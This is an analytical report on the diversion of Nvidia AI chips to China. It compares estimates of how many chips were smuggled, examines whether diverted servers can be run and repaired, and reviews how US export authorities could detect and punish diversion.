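| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

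The estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk added its 2025 figure to CNAS's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS method. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk raised its central figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment.

Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China. Its figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips diverted to other countries.

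### Adding up known cases

Epoch AI lists twelve cases from indictments and investigative reporting, excluding attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

A list like this omits undiscovered schemes, and it may include false allegations and diverted chips that never reached China. To adjust for these problems, Epoch AI discounts the allegations for inaccuracy and, in Megaspeed's case, allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 diverted chips. It then assumes that the known cases represent about 25% of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. The 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting central estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

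The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other factor, and applying one rate to every case may make the estimate too high. A scheme that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers attracts audits, so there are probably fewer undiscovered schemes of that size than small ones. However, prosecutors announced the EarthMade case about six months after Epoch AI published its list. That case involved roughly 8,500 GPUs, about 30% as many chips as in the ten smaller cases combined.

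Some chips on the list may be counted twice. Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate because press reports suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. The U.S. Department of Justice has since linked the two cases.

C4ADS (2026) used a stricter count, including only restricted Nvidia chips named explicitly in documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the average price of those 56 chips, about $30,000, the shipments would contain roughly 440 GPUs. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

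### Comparing trade and company records

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap if smugglers hid the exports from Malaysian officials but declared the imports in China. A Chinese importer may have little reason to lie, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China.

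The $3.2 billion gap could overstate smuggling through Malaysia, because countries may record lawful goods differently when the shipment passes through a third territory such as Hong Kong, and not every server contains a controlled GPU. The gap is too low as an estimate of all smuggling, because it misses other routes and goods that the importer also misdescribed.

A sudden rise in imports is weaker evidence of diversion. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building data centres at the time, so the systems may have stayed there.

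Company records can also show a gap between the chips a company imported and those accounted for. The Megaspeed figure on Epoch AI's list comes from a report that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or with a lawful buyer.

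Billing addresses are particularly misleading about where chips go. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing location, but only 1% to 2% of shipments went there. Counting every chip billed to Singapore as shipped there would make most of them appear to be missing.

### Counting sellers' offers

CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave stock figures averaged around 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. That implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

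Duplicate and false listings make such a count too high, while private deals make it too low. It also measures what is for sale at one time, which may be much more or less than sellers deliver in a year.

Epoch AI multiplied an estimated number of sellers by their annual sales. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker. This gave a central estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. A few very large sellers could account for most of that total, and journalists have seen the accounts of hardly any of them. For its headline estimate of 660,000, Epoch AI combined this result with the estimate from known cases, giving more weight to the known cases.

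Reports of actual sales are better evidence than advertisements. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) relays a Financial Times investigation that found at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in the three months after the US tightened its controls in April 2025. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews. Epoch AI estimates that this equals about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

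In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited eight smuggling networks that had each shown journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million by mid-2024. Those deals total at least $800 million, unless some of the networks were selling to one another.

### Comparing Chinese use with known supply

ChinaTalk also published a demand-based estimate that Chinese developers would need 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power to train their models and serve their users. A separate count of supply gave almost the same total.

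Subtracting legal imports, Chinese-made chips and computing rented abroad from 2.8 million H100-equivalents leaves about 410,000, which smuggling could explain. But an error in any of these figures changes the remainder by the same amount. The remainder is about 1.2 million if the three subtracted figures are all at the low end of ChinaTalk's ranges, and below zero if they are all at the high end.

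The method is a reasonable check on China's total but a poor measure of the smuggled part. It overstates smuggling if researchers overestimate demand or miss some rented computing. It understates it if many smuggled chips sit idle, because idle chips do not contribute to use.

### Turning $2.5 billion into GPUs

News reports usually give the size of a case in dollars. Converting that figure into computing power requires many assumptions, as the Super Micro case shows.

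The Justice Department says at least $510 million of the hardware went to China during a few weeks of 2025, but gives no figure for other periods. According to the indictment, "most" of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the total sent there.

In one of the EarthMade transactions, a server cost $281,000. *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu) describes an order for 300 servers at $120 million, or $400,000 each. That was a grey-market price for H100 servers and probably included a large markup, but it can stand in for the higher factory price of newer servers. Figures in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) give an average of only $227,000 per server for the failed order through Thailand, but a fifth of those servers did not contain a controlled chip.

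The calculation assumes eight GPUs per server. The diverted servers included some with H200s and some with B200s, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s. The table compares that mix, at $400,000 a server, with H200s alone, at $281,000 a server.

| Value of servers that reached China | All H200s | Half H200s, half B200s |
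|---|---|---|
| $510 million | 14,500 GPUs; 14,500 H100-equivalents | 10,200 GPUs; 16,700 H100-equivalents |
| $1.25 billion | 35,600 GPUs; 35,600 H100-equivalents | 25,000 GPUs; 41,000 H100-equivalents |
| $2.5 billion | 71,200 GPUs; 71,200 H100-equivalents | 50,000 GPUs; 82,000 H100-equivalents |

For the top right-hand cell, $510 million at $400,000 per server is 1,275 servers, which hold 10,200 GPUs. Half of the GPUs count as 1 H100-equivalent each and half as 2.27, an average of about 1.64, which gives 16,700 H100-equivalents.

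The estimates therefore range from about 10,000 to 71,000 GPUs, or 14,500 to 82,000 H100-equivalents. They depend far more on how much of the hardware reached China than on the choice of chip, because newer servers are faster but also cost more.

Epoch AI lists about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, for this case. Those figures imply a price of $250,000 for an eight-GPU server, which looks low if half the servers contained B200s. Using 82,000 H100-equivalents instead would cut the total for all known cases from 282,000 to about 223,000. This correction is substantial, but small compared with the uncertainty about undiscovered schemes.

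At the same two server prices, the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade figures would represent 64,000 to 91,000 GPUs if every missing server contained eight.

### Why the dollar figures cannot be added together

The value in a charge sheet may include goods that never moved, and it often already includes the value of goods shipped and seized. In the Houston case, adding the $50 million seized to the $160 million that Hsu's network exported or tried to export would count some GPUs twice. The $160 million would buy roughly 7,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI includes only the 1,776 it believes reached China.

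An estimate of how many chips reached China should normally exclude seized goods. In June 2026, for example, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

Adding figures from different sources causes similar problems. The Financial Times's $1 billion figure and the $510 million in the Super Micro case cover overlapping months and may include some of the same servers. The prices also differ, because a smuggled server can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged.

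Penalties are an even weaker guide to volume. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026, Gerut reports. Most of that money was unrelated to smuggled GPUs. It came from Applied Materials, which makes chip-factory equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

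ChinaTalk's count of supply allows a comparison with China's other sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

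On these figures, smuggled chips provide about 16% of the computing power available to Chinese organisations and 25% of the computing power inside China. They roughly equal all legal purchases, mainly because Nvidia could lawfully sell its best chips to China for only a few years. On Epoch AI's higher estimate, smuggled hardware would provide about a third of the computing power inside China, or from about a fifth to more than half across the estimate's 90% range.

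These shares probably understate smuggling's importance for training and overstate it for inference. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which make up almost half of the legal total in the table and are better at inference than their computing speed suggests.

A Chinese government figure gives a rough check on ChinaTalk's estimate that the chips inside China equal 1.8 million H100s. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far below ChinaTalk's estimate. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000.

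Diverted chips made up a modest share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3%, comparable to what the American developer xAI had. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI concluded that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest US cloud companies. That analysis left smuggled chips out of China's total. Epoch AI added them on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, so older comparisons based on its data understate China's share.

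Legal trade could soon give China more computing power than smuggling does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the US rule of January 2026 would let Chinese buyers purchase just under 1 million H200s. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong entered the mainland, they would add almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

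### Nvidia's objections

In 2025, Nvidia said "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Tom's Hardware contrasted this statement with reports of a healthy black market in China, and guilty pleas by Hsu and Sun have since made Nvidia's position untenable. The pleas do not prove any of the large estimates, however, because the chips that Epoch AI attributes to Hsu's network are less than 0.3% of Epoch's central estimate.

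Nvidia has also called diversion "a recipe for failure" because it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Lack of support may make the chips less useful, but it doesn't change how many arrived. ChinaTalk partly agrees with Nvidia, saying it is unclear how much smuggled hardware works in large clusters without the company's help. Still, a buyer prepared to pay $400,000 for a server presumably expected it to work.

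A better objection to the high figures is that Epoch AI's listed cases account for less than half of its estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be much lower. But the known cases would include all diverted chips only if investigators and journalists had found every scheme by April 2026, and the EarthMade charges six months later suggest that they had not.

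## Can diverted GPUs and interconnects be put to work?

A buyer in China can usually get a diverted card or eight-GPU server running without Nvidia's help. A liquid-cooled rack or a cluster of hundreds of servers is much harder to get running. Nvidia disputes even the first claim. In BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson calls using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The same article describes workshops in Shenzhen that repair hundreds of restricted GPUs a month, which suggests that their owners can use them.

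### What a GPU needs around it

A GPU card works in many ordinary servers with only a power cable and steady airflow. A module needs a baseboard made for its generation and a server that can power, cool and control it, so a loose module is of little use to most buyers.

Chinese sellers get around this by supplying whole machines. DIGITIMES reports that they sell eight-GPU B200 systems ready to run, with the software installed, and offer testing and after-sales support. In mid-2025, a system cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, or roughly $420,000 to $490,000.

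The GPU also needs a driver, the program that lets the operating system use it. Nvidia offers drivers as free downloads. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the GPU and the boards around it, can be harder to update, because updates often come through the server maker and some require a support contract.

Old software may make GPUs less reliable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Story of Two GPUs*, covers 448 A100s and 608 H100s in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. A small processor on each GPU takes over some of the driver's work. On the A100s, it failed 3,857 times in 895 days, and nearly every failure either recurred at once or left the GPU unusable until someone reset it. One recovery took 23 hours. The researchers name firmware bugs as one possible cause. The H100s had only three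 such failures in 146 days, a rate per GPU about 280 times lower, and newer drivers appear to be part of the reason.

### A card, a server and a rack

| | One H100 card | Eight-GPU H100 server | 72-GPU GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 350 W | About 10 kW | About 130 kW |
| Cooling | Server's fans | Stronger fans and a cooled room | Liquid for the processors, air for other parts |
| Links between GPUs | None needed | NVLink on the baseboard | NVLink through nine switch trays |
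| If one GPU fails | Replace the card | Replace a module | Replace a board that holds other processors too |

A single GPU is enough for many jobs. On Delta, a university system, 74% of the 1.4 million jobs submitted to GPU machines ran on one GPU, and only 2% used five or more. A company developing large models would have a very different mix of jobs.

An eight-GPU server needs a proper server room, which any competent data centre can provide. Moving the server is also manageable, since a packed unit with eight B200s weighs close to 150 kg (Wu and Olcott, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*).

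A GB300 rack needs a building with pipes, pumps and a way to get rid of heat. Lenovo's version has 18 trays of GPUs, nine trays of NVLink switches and up to eight 33 kW power shelves, some of them spare. Liquid cools the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches, while air cools the storage drives and the modules for optical cables, according to Lenovo's guide to the rack. A leak or a failed pump can stop all 72 GPUs. If the switch trays are missing, the GPUs lose their fast links to one another.

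Tom's Hardware, citing unnamed sources, reports that smugglers and their customers prefer eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks because the servers are smaller and easier to move covertly. The same sources say that smugglers have dismantled whole data centres after inspections and shipped the servers to China. Nvidia says it has seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom datacenters". The preference is plausible even if that story is false, and eight-GPU servers are a reasonable substitute for the larger racks. Super Micro, for example, sells a liquid-cooled rack that holds eight separate servers with a total of 64 B300s.

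Official help with a large installation also brings the manufacturer's staff on site. The $120 million order for 300 H100 servers was big enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection, meant to check that the equipment was properly installed, according to an account that Epoch AI quotes.

### How many GPUs would fail in a year?

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years. It cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so the owner of a diverted cluster has to bear the losses.

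Delta's operators replaced four of their 448 A100s in 895 days, or 0.36% a year, and two of the 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.82% a year. The table applies these rates to a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, the size DeepSeek used for V3, and adds two estimates that are more pessimistic.

| Basis | Annual rate | Number per year in a 2,048-GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Delta's A100s | 0.36% | 7 replacements |
| Delta's H100s | 0.82% | 17 replacements |
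| Meta's H100s, if every GPU-related stoppage meant a lost GPU | 10% | 210 replacements |
| Chinese repairers' estimate of GPU lifetimes | 20% to 50% | 410 to 1,020 repairs |

Seventeen H100s at $23,000 each would cost about $390,000, less than 1% of what the cluster's GPUs cost. But a rate calculated from two failures is very uncertain, and Delta's record is consistent with anything from about 2 to 60 a year. The rate may also be too low, because Delta's H100s were new and averaged only 20% utilisation, whereas a company that has paid black-market prices will want to run its GPUs constantly. Each of Delta's H100s was also packaged with a CPU, a design that the researchers think made them more reliable.

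Meta's experience was worse. Its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. GPU problems caused about 59% of the stoppages, and network switches and cables caused about 8%. Many of those GPUs probably worked again after a restart, so the 10% rate in the table is close to a worst case for that cluster.

The repairers' figure is higher still. They told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on workload and maintenance. But repairers mostly see GPUs that have broken, and many faults cost less to fix than a dead chip.

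For a large training job, the interruptions may matter more than the cost of parts. One failed GPU can stop every other GPU training the same model, and the operators then have to restart from the last saved copy. At Meta's rate, a 2,048-GPU cluster would stop about once a day. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time, and estimated that a larger system would need about 5% more capacity to make up for failures. That would be about 100 extra GPUs for a cluster of 2,048. An owner with no warranty needs replacement parts as well.

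### The repair market in China

About a dozen small companies were repairing restricted Nvidia GPUs in mid-2025, according to two of them in Shenzhen. They worked mainly on H100s and A100s. One of the two Shenzhen firms had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that its owners set up a separate company, which could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and advertised a test room with space for 256 servers. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs and could repair up to 200 a month.

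The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU ($1,400 to $2,800), and the second charged about 10% of the original price. Both charged far less than a new GPU costs. The work includes testing software, repairing fans and circuit boards, diagnosing memory faults and replacing broken parts. Repairing and selling the GPUs are both legal in China, but the repairers asked the reporters not to name them.

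Memory faults are probably the hardest to repair, because the memory sits in the same package as the GPU's logic die and a workshop cannot replace it as it would a fan. Both of the H100s that Delta lost had failed memory. On Delta, uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per H100 as per A100, mainly because the H100s had 2.4 times as much memory. The GPU isolated the damage itself in 92% of cases, so most errors do not require a repair.

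The two firms could repair about 8,400 GPUs a year combined, a small number compared with the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates had been diverted by the end of 2025 (range 211,000 to 1.1 million). If one in five needed repair each year, there would be about 93,000 repairs, while a dozen firms each repairing 500 a month could handle only 72,000. Either GPUs last longer than the repairers suggest, or many owners repair their own or go without repairs. Many of the chips were also still new. The published evidence on repairs mostly covers the older A100s and H100s, so it is a weak guide to how owners will cope when B200s begin to wear out.

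### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to train a model on many GPUs is to give each one its own copy of the model and different data. In each batch, every GPU calculates its own corrections to the model's parameters. Before starting the next batch, the GPUs must add these corrections together so that all the copies change in the same way. This operation is called an all-reduce.

One common method arranges N GPUs in a ring. Each GPU divides its corrections, D bytes in total, into N equal pieces. At each step it sends one piece to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 steps, each GPU holds the finished total for one piece. The GPUs then pass the finished pieces round the ring, which takes another N − 1 steps. Each GPU has therefore sent 2(N − 1) pieces of size D/N:

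Data sent per GPU = 2(N − 1)/N × D

For a model with 8 billion parameters and two-byte corrections, D is 16 GB. With eight GPUs, each sends 1.75 × 16 = 28 GB. The H100's NVLink speed of 900 GB/s counts traffic in both directions, so a GPU can send at 450 GB/s, and the exchange takes at least 0.06 seconds. If the eight GPUs were in separate machines with 50 GB/s links, the exchange would take 0.56 seconds.

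An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed needs about one second to train this model on 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Combining the corrections would add about 6% to that time over NVLink and 56% over the slower links. On an H800, with the reduced NVLink speed that the 2022 rules allowed, combining them would take 0.14 seconds. Training software reduces the delay by sending some corrections while the GPU is still calculating others, or by processing more data between exchanges.

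By the same formula, adding GPUs barely changes the amount each one sends, which rises from 28 GB to just under 32 GB with 1,024 GPUs. In a cluster of eight-GPU servers, the ring can pass through all the GPUs in one server before moving to the next, so about 32 GB has to leave each server per exchange. A server with eight 50 GB/s network adapters can split this traffic among them and finish in 0.08 seconds, while a server with only one adapter takes 0.64 seconds. Someone who obtains 128 servers but cannot connect them properly would therefore waste a large part of what they paid for.

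Running a trained model requires far less communication than training it. When a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers is split across the eight GPUs in one server, the GPUs typically exchange results twice per layer, and each GPU sends about 4.6 megabytes per token generated. Sending that data over NVLink takes about 0.01 milliseconds, while reading the model's parameters from memory takes at least 5 milliseconds. Serving 100 users at once multiplies the traffic by 100, but all of it stays on the baseboard.

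A second server can run another copy of the model for other users without exchanging data with the first, so diverted servers are useful for inference even when their owner has only an ordinary network. The main exception is a model so large that its operator spreads it over several servers, which then need fast links.

### Who makes the interconnects

American firms dominate the switches and adapters, while Chinese firms are strong in optical transceivers.

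| Part | Main US suppliers | Chinese and other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink switches | Nvidia | No equivalent in standard Nvidia systems |
| InfiniBand switches and adapters | Nvidia | Very few |
| Chips for Ethernet switches | Broadcom, Marvell, Nvidia | Huawei, Centec |
| Complete Ethernet switches | Arista, Cisco, Nvidia | Huawei, H3C, Ruijie; Accton (Taiwan) |
| Ethernet adapters | Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel, AMD | Huawei and some Chinese cloud companies |
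| Optical transceivers | Coherent | InnoLight, Eoptolink |

Many Chinese transceivers contain signal-processing chips from Broadcom or Marvell, so a data centre that buys from Chinese suppliers can still depend on American companies. Buyers have more choice for the links between servers than for those inside them. The Delta supercomputer connects its Nvidia GPUs through Slingshot, a network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and a Chinese data centre can connect Nvidia servers through Huawei's Ethernet switches. But the links Huawei makes for its own AI processors cannot replace NVLink inside an Nvidia server.

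Nvidia became the main InfiniBand supplier by buying Mellanox, an Israeli-American networking company, in 2020. China's market regulator approved the purchase on conditions that included continuing to supply Chinese customers. In September 2025, the regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had not fully complied, according to Fortune (2025). The antitrust inquiry was unrelated to smuggling.

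### Few cases involve switches or network cards

Almost all public diversion cases concern GPUs and the servers that contain them. Epoch AI lists twelve alleged schemes and counts each in GPUs, and the charges the U.S. Department of Justice announced on 8 December 2026 also concern servers. Network adapters may well have travelled inside those machines, but investigators had little reason to count them separately. The thefts of switches and optical cables in the United States have no known link to exports.

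One procurement record does name a switch, Nvidia's Quantum-2 QM9700 for InfiniBand networks. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists it in a contract for a medical AI platform at Peking University's Health Science Centre, along with Dell storage and a Huawei server. The QM9700 has 64 ports that each carry 50 GB/s, enough to connect eight servers with eight adapters each.

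The contract shows that the university had chosen a supplier, but not that the switch arrived or that anyone broke US law. C4ADS describes the networking hardware as subject to US export controls, a category that includes hardware that does not always need a licence. The rules for ordinary buyers are looser for switches than for GPUs, so much of this trade may be legal. That would help explain why prosecutors have brought so few cases, though they may also pay less attention to a switch than to the far more expensive servers it connects.

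## How do authorities detect and punish diversion?

When the public record shows how a scheme was discovered, it was usually through a payment, an email or a tip, and seldom through a routine check. Avellar and Grunewald looked for more effective checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. They rated each by how reliably it would detect diversion by state-linked buyers, companies that buy through shells, and brokers who supply forbidden customers. A "high" rating means all three groups would find the check hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means one with moderate resources could. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than tests.

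| Method | What it examines | Who does it | Cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | The paper trail for a random sample of chips | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Modest, because software can do much of the reading | Low |
| Customer checks | The buyer's owners, directors and plans | The exporter or an auditor | Staff time or a screening service | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Whether the exporter did them properly | An auditor; BIS reviews high-risk cases | An outside review for each large customer | Medium |
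| Business cross-checks | Whether the buyer's business explains its order | An auditor | Local expertise | Low |
| On-site inspection | The machines and their serial numbers | BIS or an auditor | High: travel and skilled staff | High |
| Fixed cameras | Live video of the server rooms | BIS or an auditor | Less than a visit, after installation | Medium |
| Guided video tours | Racks that the auditor asks to see | BIS or an auditor | Less than a visit | Medium |
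| Random returns | A named chip, sent in by its owner | The owner and US embassy staff | A chip registry, secure storage and training | High |
| Cloud audits | Computing supplied to each customer | The cloud provider, then BIS or an auditor | The provider's staff time | Medium |

The researchers also give a high rating to using signal delay to measure a chip's distance from known servers. It is the only method whose cost they estimate in dollars.

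### Checking papers and customers

A document check compares the licence, export declaration, invoice, waybill and warehouse log for the same chips. It reveals when a shipment of 100 servers has shrunk to 60 on the way, but a careful forger can make all the documents agree. BIS also cannot readily demand a foreign reseller's files, so Avellar and Grunewald would limit the method to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. Their list of documents doesn't include bank records, although the warning sign in the ALX case was payments from companies that never received the goods.

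Exporters already ask customers for details such as an address, an incorporation date and financial statements. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also trace the buyer's owners and directors, find out where the chips will run, and screen all the names against US restricted-party lists. An exporter that did this would probably have asked why a property company such as Janford Realtor needed GPUs. But screening services can miss owners who aren't in their databases, and a check before the sale can't detect a later diversion.

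In the Janford case, prosecutors allege that the seller was part of the scheme. An independent audit could expose such a scheme, unless the seller leaves the customer out of its reports. BIS could look for omissions by comparing the reports with shipment records. Checking whether an order fits the customer's business is a weaker safeguard, because a cloud company can plausibly explain almost any number of GPUs.

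Cloud audits deal with computing that a customer rents. The provider calculates how much work each customer's GPUs have done:

Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of GPUs

A customer that runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 10²⁴ operations. That is 1% of the 10²⁶ operations at which the abandoned diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. The rule of November 2026 instead depends on capacity, so an auditor would also need to know how many GPUs restricted customers could use at once. A customer can split its work among several providers, none of which sees all of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

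### Inspecting the hardware

Before an on-site inspection, the data centre sends a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of the machines. The Super Micro case involved alleged replicas and a defendant who allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to verify the identity of the people who meet them, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. Their "high" rating makes sense only for an inspection that includes these steps.

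Inspecting a site by video saves the inspector a trip, but the inspector cannot touch anything. Fixed cameras can carry a cryptographic certificate, and each can be placed in view of another to reveal tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to monitor nuclear material. On a guided video tour, an employee carries the camera while the inspector makes unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. AI-generated video is the main threat to both methods.

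Another limit of all these inspections is that even a perfect check of a declared data centre reveals nothing about GPUs in an undeclared building. The nuclear agency discovered the same limit in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Under random returns, owners would send chips in for inspection, so inspectors would not have to visit. BIS would name a serial number, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that GPU to a US embassy or consulate by an established courier. Because the deadline is short, a GPU that meets it was probably already in the country. The embassy would need staff who can recognise a replica or a GPU bearing another GPU's serial number, and BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip, which does not exist.

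### How many chips must an inspector check?

Suppose that a share *d* of the chips on a list is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* chips are all present with probability of about (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

Chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because each pick slightly changes what remains on the list. If 100 of a data centre's 2,000 GPUs are missing, *d* is 0.05. Checking 10 GPUs from the list then gives a 40% chance of finding at least one missing, and checking 59 gives a 95% chance.

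| Share missing | 10 chips checked | 30 chips checked | 100 chips checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Checking 59 GPUs is about as likely to reveal a 5% loss from a stock of 200,000 as from a stock of 2,000, because the formula does not include the size of the stock. But 5% of 200,000 is 10,000 GPUs. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of just 100 from the larger stock, an inspector would have to check about 6,000. The checks should also cover different servers, because diverters tend to take whole machines, and checking eight GPUs in one server therefore reveals little more than checking one.

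Random returns look more burdensome than Avellar and Grunewald suggest. They argue that returns would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make, since operators replace about nine GPUs a year for every 2,000. That is right if BIS requests a few GPUs from a whole country, but testing one 2,000-GPU site for a 5% loss would take 59 returns, more than six times a year's normal replacements.

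The calculation fails if the list is false. Megaspeed, for example, reportedly imported about 50,000 more GPUs than the 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued. If those 50,000 were missing, inspectors who checked 10 GPUs chosen at random from the import records would have had a 99% chance of discovering that at least one was gone. If they had chosen from Nvidia's catalogue instead, they would have found nothing wrong however many they checked, provided the 86,000 were still there.

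False labels also lower the chance of detection. If the inspector recognises only a share *q* of the substitutes, the chance falls to about 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ, where *d* is the share of GPUs missing and *n* is the number of checks. When half the GPUs are missing and every substitute is obvious, five checks give a 97% chance of detection. If the inspector recognises only one substitute in ten, it takes 59 checks to reach 95%. If the inspector recognises none of them, no number of checks will detect the diversion.

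### The size of BIS

BIS has few people to carry out such checks. Kessler, who runs the bureau, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, compared with 12 export control officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If each of the 25 visited one site a week, they would make about 1,250 visits a year to cover every kind of controlled product.

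| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's whole budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The request would pay for 290 new special agents, 57 enforcement analysts, and 38 engineers who could testify as expert witnesses, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026).

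The House Appropriations Committee approved the full $450 million. That is $215 million above the 2026 level, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November. The bill would provide $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

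Neither bill had become law by early December, two months into the fiscal year. A stopgap law was funding the government, apparently until 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws normally hold agencies near the previous year's spending, so BIS could not count on the new agents. Even the Senate figure would be a 76% increase. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that $450 million would be enough and describe BIS's technology as outdated.

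### Fines and prosecutions

BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, or ban a company from receiving US exports. For servers worth $510 million, the maximum civil penalty would be just over $1 billion. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, who called the earlier penalties "anemic". The main recent settlements were $252 million from Applied Materials, $95 million from Cadence and $36 million from the German company Bosch, none of them over smuggled GPUs.

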